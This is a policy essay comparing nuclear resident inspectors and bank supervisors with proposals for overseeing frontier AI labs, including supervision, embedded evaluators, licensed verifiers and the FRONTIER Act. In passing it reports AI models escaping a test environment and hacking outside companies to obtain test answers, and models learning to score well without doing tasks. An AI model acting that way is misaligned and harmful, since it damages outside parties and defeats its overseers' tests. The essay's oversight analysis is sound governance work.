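# Whether resident regulators fit frontier AI labs whose work happens in code and the cloud

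## Resident regulators and where a frontier AI lab's work happens

A resident regulator is a government or international official who works permanently at the firm he or she regulates. The best-known American ones work at nuclear power plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, keeps at least two inspectors per plant. Some writers on AI policy have suggested the same arrangement for frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. It may not carry over, because a reactor stays in one place, while an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file has the model. A lab's staff train the model on chips that may be several states away, and they can use it for their own projects before anyone outside the lab has tried it.

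### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors traveled to reactors from five regional offices. They spent about 25 percent of their time at the plants and most of the rest preparing for visits and writing them up, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by the audit agency of Congress. The agency therefore had to trust much of what reactor owners told it. A trial began in June 1974, with two inspectors living near four sites. A 1977 study recommended full-time residents, using criteria that GAO called "very subjective", and the commissioners agreed. The first twenty started in 1978. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 sped up the program, and by 1981 every operating plant had residents, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a post by the Union of Concerned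 Scientists, an advocacy group.

The NRC now has about 150 resident inspectors, a few of them at fuel factories and construction sites. It stationed inspectors at plants to learn more about conditions there, check the plant's people and equipment independently, and respond faster when something went wrong. Residents usually live nearby. They must disclose any earlier ties to plant staff, the agency discourages them from socializing with plant employees, and none may stay at one plant longer than seven years. In 1979, GAO worried that an inspector who knew most of the workforce by first name might begin to defend the plant against outsiders.

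Resident inspectors at nuclear plants get their access from a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70. According to the text on FindLaw, a license holder must open its records, premises and activities to inspection wherever they relate to the license. It must provide a free on-site office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. Once residents have passed the identity, security and radiation checks, it must also give them "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

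The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2515 Appendix D Plant Status* (2026), in force since July 1, sets out the resident inspectors' routine. Inspectors walk through the control room looking for alarms, components in unexpected positions and readings that do not fit what the plant is doing. Several times a week, they read the operators' logs and compare them with what they saw on the control boards. They sit in on shift turnovers and planning meetings, and tour the plant for corrosion, standing water, loose anchor bolts, scaffolding near safety equipment and tired workers. If one issue takes more than about half an hour, the inspector switches to a formal inspection procedure, and can hand specific problems to regional specialists. Inspectors can use the plant's own photographs and video to check areas where radiation keeps people out. Employees also bring residents their safety concerns.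 Residents do not operate the plant, and GAO found nobody who thought an inspector should ever take the controls.

Much of this does not count as inspection. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site at 2,012 hours a year, from residents and regional staff together. That is about one person's working year, though the site has at least two residents. The paper proposed deep cuts to those hours but took the two residents as a fixed assumption, because of the value of daily observation and quick response to events. The commissioners adopted the plan on March 25, 2026. With related changes, it cuts baseline hours by 38 percent, and inspectors will work remotely wherever documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor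 Oversight Process*.

The assumption covers only today's large reactors. The NRC has not decided whether newer designs need resident inspectors. A newer NRC rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows for sites without one, where the owner only has to provide temporary space for visiting inspectors.

Residence describes where an official works, and it can be combined with other kinds of oversight. In a periodic inspection, officials visit at intervals to check particular things against rules, as the NRC's regional teams still do. An audit compares a firm's records or controls with a stated standard, usually for a past period, and is often done by a private firm for a fee. Supervision is oversight of a whole firm by officials who can demand information and act on it at their discretion. Supervisors may work inside the firm or off-site, and bank examiners do both. Embedded evaluators are private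 testers who work inside an AI company by contract but have no legal powers.

### How a model moves through a lab

A model's weights start as random numbers. In pre-training, a large set of chips processes an enormous body of text and other data, and a program adjusts the weights a little at each step so that the model predicts the data better. OpenAI reported training its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. One continuous process, called a training run, produces the weights and a stream of data about the run, such as which chips are busy, which jobs have failed and how fast the errors are falling. All of this is stored on servers in a data center. The engineers who monitor the run may be at headquarters or at home, since they need only a laptop, a network connection and the right permissions. The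 data center's operator can see the power draw and the broken hardware, but ordinarily not much of what the chips are computing.

Another company often operates the data centers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity across two data-center clusters, according to SpaceX's prospectus as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It also has a deal with Google, reportedly for up to a million chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, on an investor site, also lists more than $100 billion committed to Amazon over ten years, and leased Google-designed chips in data centers reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the papers the company filed before selling shares to the public.

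Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Post-training addresses this, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt leaves a transcript of what the model did and wrote. A model can also learn at this stage to score well without doing the task, and the transcripts contain the evidence of this. They are stored on company servers, and there are far too many for people to read, so labs use other software to review them. OpenAI described "universal monitoring" of full transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, for Astra and similar models.

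Throughout, the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Copies may exist in several data centers, and anyone with permission to read the storage can load one and run it. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and isolates the systems around them.

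Evaluation means testing a checkpoint for what it can do and how it behaves. Most of it happens inside the company, on rented or owned chips, and the results go to internal teams first. The public sees a selection in the system card, the report that a lab issues with a model. Outsiders do some of the testing. Anthropic reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Outside testers typically work through a connection to the company's servers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get days rather than weeks and cannot look inside the model. Two of the groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

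The next stage is internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work. OpenAI made Astra pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before staff could use it. After that, the model may write code, run experiments and read internal documents for employees wherever they are. Willison (2026), in the software blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted a passage of an Anthropic system card about the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development". Mowshowitz called this the core of Anthropic's business plan. Internal use produces transcripts and new code, which only the company can see by default.

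When labs do release a model, the release is partial. Anthropic issued one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. Customers send requests and get answers, but the weights stay on servers that the lab or its cloud suppliers run.

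### Four objections

One argument against resident regulators at AI labs is that they would have nothing to look at in person. Resident inspectors are useful because they can notice problems that never reach the paperwork, such as a puddle, a missing bolt or an operator nodding off. In 1979, GAO found that residents were spending too much of their time on records that regional inspectors already reviewed. At a lab there are only records. A hall of chips looks and sounds the same whether the model being trained is dangerous or harmless, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. If a model cheats on its tests, any sign of it would be in a transcript, which a regulator could read as easily in Washington as in San Francisco. Working on site would therefore give a resident nothing useful beyond a login to the lab's systems.

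Resident regulators would be harder to recruit and train for AI labs than for nuclear plants. The NRC can recruit from the Navy's nuclear program, industry and engineering schools. Candidates must satisfy a board of examiners, and they return every three years for training on their own type of reactor. They check plants against written limits that engineers settled long ago. Even so, GAO complained that early residents at one broad class of reactor trained only on a Westinghouse simulator, including those going to plants designed by other companies. The NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years. AI has no agreed measure of a safe model that regulators could be taught, and developers often cannot explain why a model does what it does. The few people able to judge a reinforcement-learning run are those labs most want to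 hire, at salaries no government pays. An official who cannot follow the work would depend on what the lab chooses to explain.

The speed of AI development makes oversight harder. Nuclear oversight can be slow because reactors change slowly. In 2026, NRC staff concluded that the safety categories they had drawn up in 1999 were still right. The agency's latest revision took almost five months to get from staff paper to working manual, which is quick for a regulator. The 319-page Fable 5 system card appeared in that period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on July 24 and repeated the company's judgment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By the time of Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low rather than very low, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Inside the lab, researchers change training recipes, graders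 and permissions from week to week, now with the models' help. An inspector's accurate findings could be out of date by the time a superior reads them.

Finally, a frontier AI lab has no single site where a regulator could be resident. The nuclear rule is written for a fenced site with a control room, where the inspector's office gives access to everything. A lab has a headquarters, staff working from home in several time zones, and chips in buildings that belong to other companies. An official at headquarters would see people working at computers. An official at a data center would see server racks in a building where another company controls access, and the lab could move its next job to another state. Covering every location would also be expensive. GAO estimated that round-the-clock presence at a single nuclear plant would take five or six inspectors, and training runs also continue overnight.

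### Access, frequency and place

These objections tend to conflate what an overseer may see, how often the overseer looks, and where the overseer has to be. Resident inspectors have an employee's access and use it every working day from an office on site. This combination is so familiar that people treat it as one thing.

The NRC's history shows that inspectors can have access to a plant without being stationed there. Before 1978, inspectors who drove out from regional offices could already examine plants and their records. The resident program mainly changed how often inspectors looked and how close they were. The 2026 revision moves some inspections the other way, with specialists reading the same documents from a regional office.

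Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. They sort outside testing by how deeply testers can probe the model, how much the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Depth runs from sending questions and reading answers up to full access to the model's internal calculations, with permission to retrain it. A tester with the fullest access for three days may learn less than one with moderate access for a month. Location comes up under security precautions rather than as a category of its own, with on-site reading rooms and escorts for cases where a company will not let material leave the building.

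The complaints about physical plant and scattered sites are therefore mostly about where oversight happens, and the complaint about speed is mostly about how often it happens. Lack of expertise is a different problem, because it would limit how much an official could understand from a transcript, wherever and however often they read it.

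## Proposals to station officials inside AI companies

People who want overseers inside AI labs disagree about who the overseers should be. Some want civil servants with legal powers, and others want private evaluators whom the government can call on. One proposal would send American and Chinese inspectors into each other's labs. Supporters mostly agree that overseers should see far more than labs now show outsiders. None of the proposals simply copies the nuclear program.

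### Officials with wide powers

The fullest legal design is in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a 2025 paper by Peter Wills. He argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the danger of giving public servants so much latitude, and supervision has a real chance of working. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

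In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes a system in which a legislature would forbid some activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision, in effect a licensing requirement. Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They would also find out about models that a company uses internally and has not announced. Early on, they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one lab to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the license. Supervisors would not need an office at the lab to use any of these powers.

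Bennett, in an essay on the web forum LessWrong that builds on Wills's paper, argues for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a team of officials follows one company all the time and gets to know it well. He treats stationing the team permanently at the company as a practical choice. Nuclear inspectors need to be at the plant because the dangerous processes are physical. Bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, so some agencies station staff inside banks and others don't. Bennett expects AI to be more like banking.

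He would give supervisors any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. The obvious place to start is a model's written reasoning and its output logs. Supervisors might also test versions of a model that will answer harmful requests, study a model's internal calculations, or look through training data if they suspect someone has planted harmful examples in it. He would leave out training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive and, he thinks, unlikely to interest a supervisor. That exclusion looks doubtful if the main worry is a lab using its models to improve their successors, because the training methods would then be changing.

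Most of the work in Bennett's scheme would be routine. Software would process a steady flow of data from the company's internal monitoring, and officials would meet their counterparts regularly. Occasionally a team would investigate one question in depth, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising safety result. As in banking, supervisors would first check whether the company manages its risks competently and would examine the risks directly only when they had a reason to. Bennett would put officials in the building for only one task, studying a model's internals, and he would do so for security reasons.

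### Evaluators instead of officials

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants people who are not government officials inside the labs full-time. In his essay *Send Them In*, a few people from an outside organization would always be present in a lab's internal chat and cafeteria, reading logs and asking to talk to executives. After an incident, the government could also send evaluators to find out what happened. Embedded evaluators today depend on the company's invitation, but under this proposal the government would back their access.

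Leicht prefers outside evaluators to government officials mainly because the government lacks the people. The National Security Agency can run some tests of models. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISSI (then still called CAISI), has talented staff but is caught up in the department's politics. Several senior officials also want control of AI policy, and one agency's expertise could be wasted if another wins control. An outside group can work for whichever agency wins. Evaluators already know the labs' staff and their jargon, and Leicht predicts that if government experts joined a company's chat channel, the channel would go quiet. He also dislikes having political officials in the daily business of private companies, which he associates with the Chinese Communist Party.

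Leicht's evaluators could not give labs orders. If they saw something alarming, they would alert someone in the government, and the White House would call the lab's chief executive. Leicht would prefer a law and calls this arrangement objectionable, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected labs to comply because they had share sales and political relationships to protect. This basis for oversight is fragile because it depends on who holds office and how they feel about a particular company, and it gets weaker once a lab decides it can withstand a fight with the government. Leicht also accepts that somebody in government must oversee the evaluators, so the government would still need some of the expertise he says it lacks.

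### Inspectors from a rival country

The most intrusive proposal is Whole-Lab Inspection, from the August 2026 guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* in AI Frontiers. It is meant to let the United States and China check that both are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Inspectors from each country would work on site in the other's labs and data centers, with read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and compute records. They could also question employees and examine hardware. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security but could not operate anything.

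According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors would need permission to read these records and could use AI agents to search them. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check what each is for. They could also limit how long agents work without human involvement. To enforce limits on post-training, they would measure how much a model's abilities had improved and check which skills its training data targeted. Governments might allow safety training or narrow medical work and forbid the rest.

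The commentary argues that a slowdown need not wait for monitoring technology that no state could defeat. This is persuasive for large training runs, because a run that occupies a whole data center is hard to hide from an inspector who reads the job records every day. It is less persuasive for small experiments, because inspectors working for a rival government would often have to judge whether an experiment makes models safer or only more capable. Inspectors inside the known labs would also miss a secret project somewhere else, so the plan relies on counting chips too.

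### The argument they share

The common argument for these proposals is that there are few frontier companies, an accident could be very damaging, the work changes quickly, and a company can game any report it writes about itself.

The small number of companies is the easiest premise to accept. Bennett counts three to six in the United States, compared with 54 nuclear plants. Teams of 15 to 20 people, the size the Federal Reserve assigned to each of its largest banks in 2014, would total 45 to 120 officials across the industry. Financial regulators usually recover the cost of such teams through fees on the firms. The number of companies may grow, though, because abilities that only the leading labs have today tend to become cheaper to reproduce. Bennett concedes that the same regime might be impractical for more companies.

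The stakes are harder to establish. Wills accepts that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, but treats this as a reason for supervision, which lets the government watch and learn without yet imposing rigid rules. Bennett assumes that AI risks are at least on the scale of those in finance and nuclear power. The best recent evidence shows smaller harms. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Neither episode was a catastrophe, but in both, models did real damage outside the tests their makers had set up.

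The speed of the work is a strong reason to inspect it often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. They would review slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, respond to major events such as releases when they happen, and leave the fastest changes to automated monitoring. Bennett adds that the worst dangers may come from models a company uses internally, and that a test before public release would catch these dangers late or not at all. A data connection can provide the frequent access this requires without an office at the company.

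Bennett reasons that companies learn to game predictable reporting requirements, meeting them while ignoring their purpose, and that this is harder to do with an official who can demand anything. He says he does not know whether AI companies are especially prone to gaming. The summer's incidents suggest a different weakness in self-reporting. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement, so any report it wrote before then could have been honest and still wrong. An outsider with the logs might have caught the problem earlier, but only by noticing something the company's own staff had missed.

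Even with full access, supervisors would depend on the company to sort and summarize its information, because there is too much to read. Employees who want to hide something can also talk in person. This is the only point in the shared argument that favors an office, since supervisors who eat lunch with the staff may hear things that are never logged. The same closeness makes supervisors more likely to side with the company, especially if it might later hire them at a much higher salary. Wills's remedies, as Bennett lists them, include rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before they can join a firm they supervised, and moving traditional on-site work off-site. Moving supervisors off-site to keep them independent would also reduce their informal contact with staff.

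Governments also need people who can understand what the access reveals. Wills hopes they can recruit them by offering public service and real decision-making power in place of a lab's salary. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are less hopeful in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They say that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource, inside and outside government, and that the science of such testing is not settled.

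### Licensed private verifiers

If the government cannot hire enough experts, it could license private organizations to do the work. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University calls this "regulatory markets", and the policy analyst Dean Ball calls his version "private governance". In both, the state sets a level of safety and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), which compete to certify that developers reach it. Ball's scheme is voluntary, and developers who join get protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. His idea has something in common with supervision, because Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

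Supporters think private verifiers can adapt faster than an agency. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that verifiers can update their methods without Congress rewriting a technical standard. Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, stresses that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield also expect licensing to create a profession of engineers and auditors outside the labs.

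The main objection, raised in the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. Nguyen and colleagues, like many critics of industry-funded oversight, compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which issuers paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk losing their own money if they misjudged a developer.

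Freedman and Hadfield say insurers find catastrophic AI risk hard to cover today because they have no trusted outside assessment to rely on, so an insurance market might need verifiers before it could replace them. An insurer's loss is also capped at the policy limit, however much damage a model does.

It is also unclear whether enough verifiers exist. Freedman and Hadfield cite METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the large audit firms as evidence that much of the expertise already exists. Leicht thinks only METR comes close to doing the whole job. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do it first and hand it over gradually, keeping the authority to act. Licensing private firms therefore shifts the shortage of experts to those firms without solving it, although they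 can pay more than a government can.

Connecticut enacted a pilot this year under which it may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Virginia has ordered a study. The Institute for Law and AI reports that a California bill offering developers protection from liability failed this session, but Leicht counted California among the states that had adopted the approach.

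### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the federal version on June 2, 2026, as a discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. State-licensed verifiers would have audited large developers twice a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

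On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the frontier AI part as a separate bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, which would help keep the number of companies small.

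Each of these very large developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could ask at any time for unredacted records, systems and interviews with staff. It would cover the company's internal use of models as well as public releases, and would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. If the verifier learned that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. The department could demand an extra assessment whenever it needed one. The bill doesn't station anyone permanently at the lab, but a verifier could use its access every day.

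The verifier could recommend changes but not order them. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, which would rule out some of the pressure by phone that Leicht's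 plan needs.

The bill deals with only part of the referee problem. The government would license verifiers, check their independence from the industry and revoke a license if the models they approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Congress's audit agency would report on the market every year. But the developer would still choose its verifier. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, with an exception for willful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little more than its license.

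The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees and was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month that no AI safety bill had enough support to move. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Another, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a way to shut down powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a third, unpublished bill. As Roll Call describes them, none of the three would station officials in a lab.

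Opponents argue that companies should regulate themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson said labs can slow down if they want to, and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. None of these bills would impose a moratorium, though a license that an agency can withhold might still slow a company. Wills acknowledges that supervisors could block useful products and that companies may not know in advance how to comply.

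Not all labs reject oversight. OpenAI's June blueprint would turn several state laws into a federal one, override the states and strengthen CAISSI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry pays for and a federal agency oversees. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States, which would in effect be a license. Because review would happen around release, it could miss months of internal use.

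### How far the job might spread

Officials with broad access to a company could end up policing much more than catastrophic risk. Wills worries that the scope of supervision will grow over time, which would raise costs and distract supervisors from the worst dangers. Bennett gives privacy and discrimination as examples of issues that lawmakers might add. He would send those issues to other regulators, but admits that this would be hard in practice.

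The FRONTIER Act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk is meant to prevent this. Others want a broader remit from the start. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, along with misuse, unintended behavior and theft. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Their point about trust is reasonable, but it doesn't require the same people to do all of this work. A team with access to unreleased models needs rare skills and strict security, and most questions about jobs or discrimination do not require that access.

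### The cost of letting more people in

All these schemes add people who could leak a lab's secrets. Wills lists this risk among the drawbacks of supervision, because attackers might target the supervisors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier lab would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A regulator or a verifier with several clients would know many companies' secrets, while a lab's employee usually knows only one company's.

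Labs already run the risk of theft by their own employees, and a few dozen vetted officials would not add much to the number of people who could steal something. A live feed from a lab to a government office may be the bigger risk, since it would be one more outside connection to defend.

Reviewing sensitive material only on site avoids some of this. Bennett would have supervisors study model internals at the company's offices so that they never hold their own copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize what auditors may not read. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying during the annual compliance audit and require auditors to work on its premises. For licensed verifiers, the Act requires security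 measures to be reasonable and narrow, and the verifier must report any material limit on its access. The stricter wording for verifiers is useful because a company could otherwise use security rules to obstruct an auditor it disliked.

On-site review protects a lab's files better than its ideas, because an expert who has read its training methods will remember much of them. Even so, protecting files is a better reason to put overseers in the building than anything they might observe there. This reason applies only while they are handling the most sensitive material.

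Whole-Lab Inspection faces a harder version of the problem because its inspectors would work for a foreign rival. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, since employees change jobs, researchers publish, companies discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and states can bribe insiders or break into networks. Some of that is surely true, but such leaks are partial and often late. Inspectors would have current code, messages and experiment logs, and could question the people who wrote them. Whichever country was ahead would give away more than it received. AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads for more than two decades. But reading a lab's code, unlike counting warheads, could teach an inspector how to build the next model. The exchange would be easier to accept once a slowdown was in force, because neither country could freely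 use what it learned to train something more powerful. A domestic version, with inspectors from the lab's own government, would avoid most of this difficulty, and AI Frontiers thinks a country could set one up quickly after a political shock.

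## Large-bank supervision in the United States and Britain

Bank supervisors already have most of the powers that Wills wants for officials overseeing AI labs. Banks are also the closest precedent for a company whose risks are in its data. A bank can fail because of a trading position, a fall in the value of its bonds or an error in the software that estimates its losses, and an inspector walking through its offices would see none of these.

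Three American agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

### How a supervisory team works

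*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), written by staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the bank supervised twelve of the largest financial firms. Each firm had its own team, which in 2014 ranged from the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff and averaged 12. About nine specialists in risks such as bad loans or faulty models joined a typical team for the long term. A senior officer led the team and dealt with the firm's chief executive and board, while other members worked with its finance chief, the heads of its businesses and its internal auditors.

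Before 2011, the New York Fed's risk specialists moved from firm to firm as projects came up, and fewer than 5 percent spent most of their time on one firm. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed wanted people who understood how each firm made money and the risks involved, and the share working mainly on one firm rose above 30 percent.

Most of the work was routine. A team could ask for any report the firm produced. It received many, including those written for the board, daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, and had access to the firm's internal reporting systems. Nobody could read all of this closely, so supervisors looked mainly for changes. They met managers regularly, sometimes without an agenda, and often asked several people the same question because conflicting answers could point to a problem.

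When something looked wrong, the team could informally ask for more data, test some transactions and hold detailed meetings. It could also open an examination, which began with a letter to the firm and a memo listing the questions to answer, and ended with a meeting and a written report. Supervisors often preferred the informal route because examinations took longer to start and finish. About half of the teams' work involved comparing several firms at once, for example by reviewing whether each had enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses).

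The mildest formal finding is a "matter requiring attention", which requires the firm to fix a problem within a reasonable time. A "matter requiring immediate attention" covers urgent risks and problems that a firm has failed to fix. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the twelve firms received about 1,340 ordinary findings, 160 urgent ones and 20 formal enforcement actions. The firms took an average of 1.4 years to fix the ordinary findings resolved in that period, and about 660 were still open at the end. Supervisors keep both types of finding confidential but publish most formal orders. Secrecy makes it safer for a bank to share bad news, but outsiders then find it hard to judge whether supervision works. Eisenbach and colleagues did not try to measure that.

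The New York Fed's teams had offices at the firms they supervised, and for about ten years they spent roughly 90 percent of their hours there. By 2014 the figure was about 55 percent, and the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently to its own offices. It did so because remote access to the firms' systems had become much easier, supervisors of different firms could share information more readily if they worked together, and it wanted its analysts to be more independent. The teams kept their access and their daily reports.

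In 2012, the OCC had about 65 examiners and related staff working on site at JPMorgan Chase, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). They carried out about 60 examinations a year, each lasting three to six weeks, and also read the bank's regular reports.

British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety of banks, collects data and internal papers, meets executives and directors, and visits banks for particular reviews. If it wants a closer look, it can order a report from an outside expert, whom British law calls a "skilled person", and make the bank pay. Skilled persons are a little like the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, except that the regulator decides what they examine and can choose them itself. A bank must also get the regulator's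 permission before using its own models to calculate how much capital it needs.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on trades that its on-site examiners learned about from the press. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion in excess deposits, made the trades. A group in its London office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The face value of the group's net holdings grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. Reporters called the trader behind the position the London Whale.

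The office tracked its risk with five measures, each with a limit or a warning level. From January through April 2012, it exceeded them more than 330 times, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. One measure, value at risk, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. In late January, while the office was over its limit, it hurriedly adopted a new model that cut the estimate in half. The bank later found that the new model had formula errors and relied on staff entering data by hand, and it went back to the old model in May.

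The OCC received much of this information at the time. The bank promptly listed the breaches in its standard reports, and it informed examiners of the new model and its lower results in a routine notice. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's investigators found no sign that anyone at the agency had analyzed the breaches or asked what was causing them. The OCC also did not ask how the office had made about $400 million on one bet in late 2011.

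The bank also withheld a lot from the OCC. It left the portfolio out of the lists it gave the agency from 2007 on. In January 2012, it told examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio, then tripled it. In February and March, it dropped key figures from its reports on the office, and the OCC did not notice. The story broke on April 6. By the end of the month, the bank had reassured the OCC enough that the agency considered the matter closed. In May, the bank announced that it had lost $2 billion.

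The Treasury's inspector general, which audits the OCC, found in *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014) that examiners had criticized the underlying weakness, the Chief Investment Office's risk management, in 2010 but had not checked whether the bank fixed it. Examiners told the auditors that they relied on judgment rather than set procedures to supervise trading. They also lacked the right skills. The OCC's capital markets team at JPMorgan had ten staff, who spent most of their time on the much larger investment bank, and the agency assigned no derivatives expert to the Chief Investment Office until about April 2012. Scott Waterhouse, the OCC's lead examiner at the bank, later admitted that the agency "should have been all over" the portfolio from the first day, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*.

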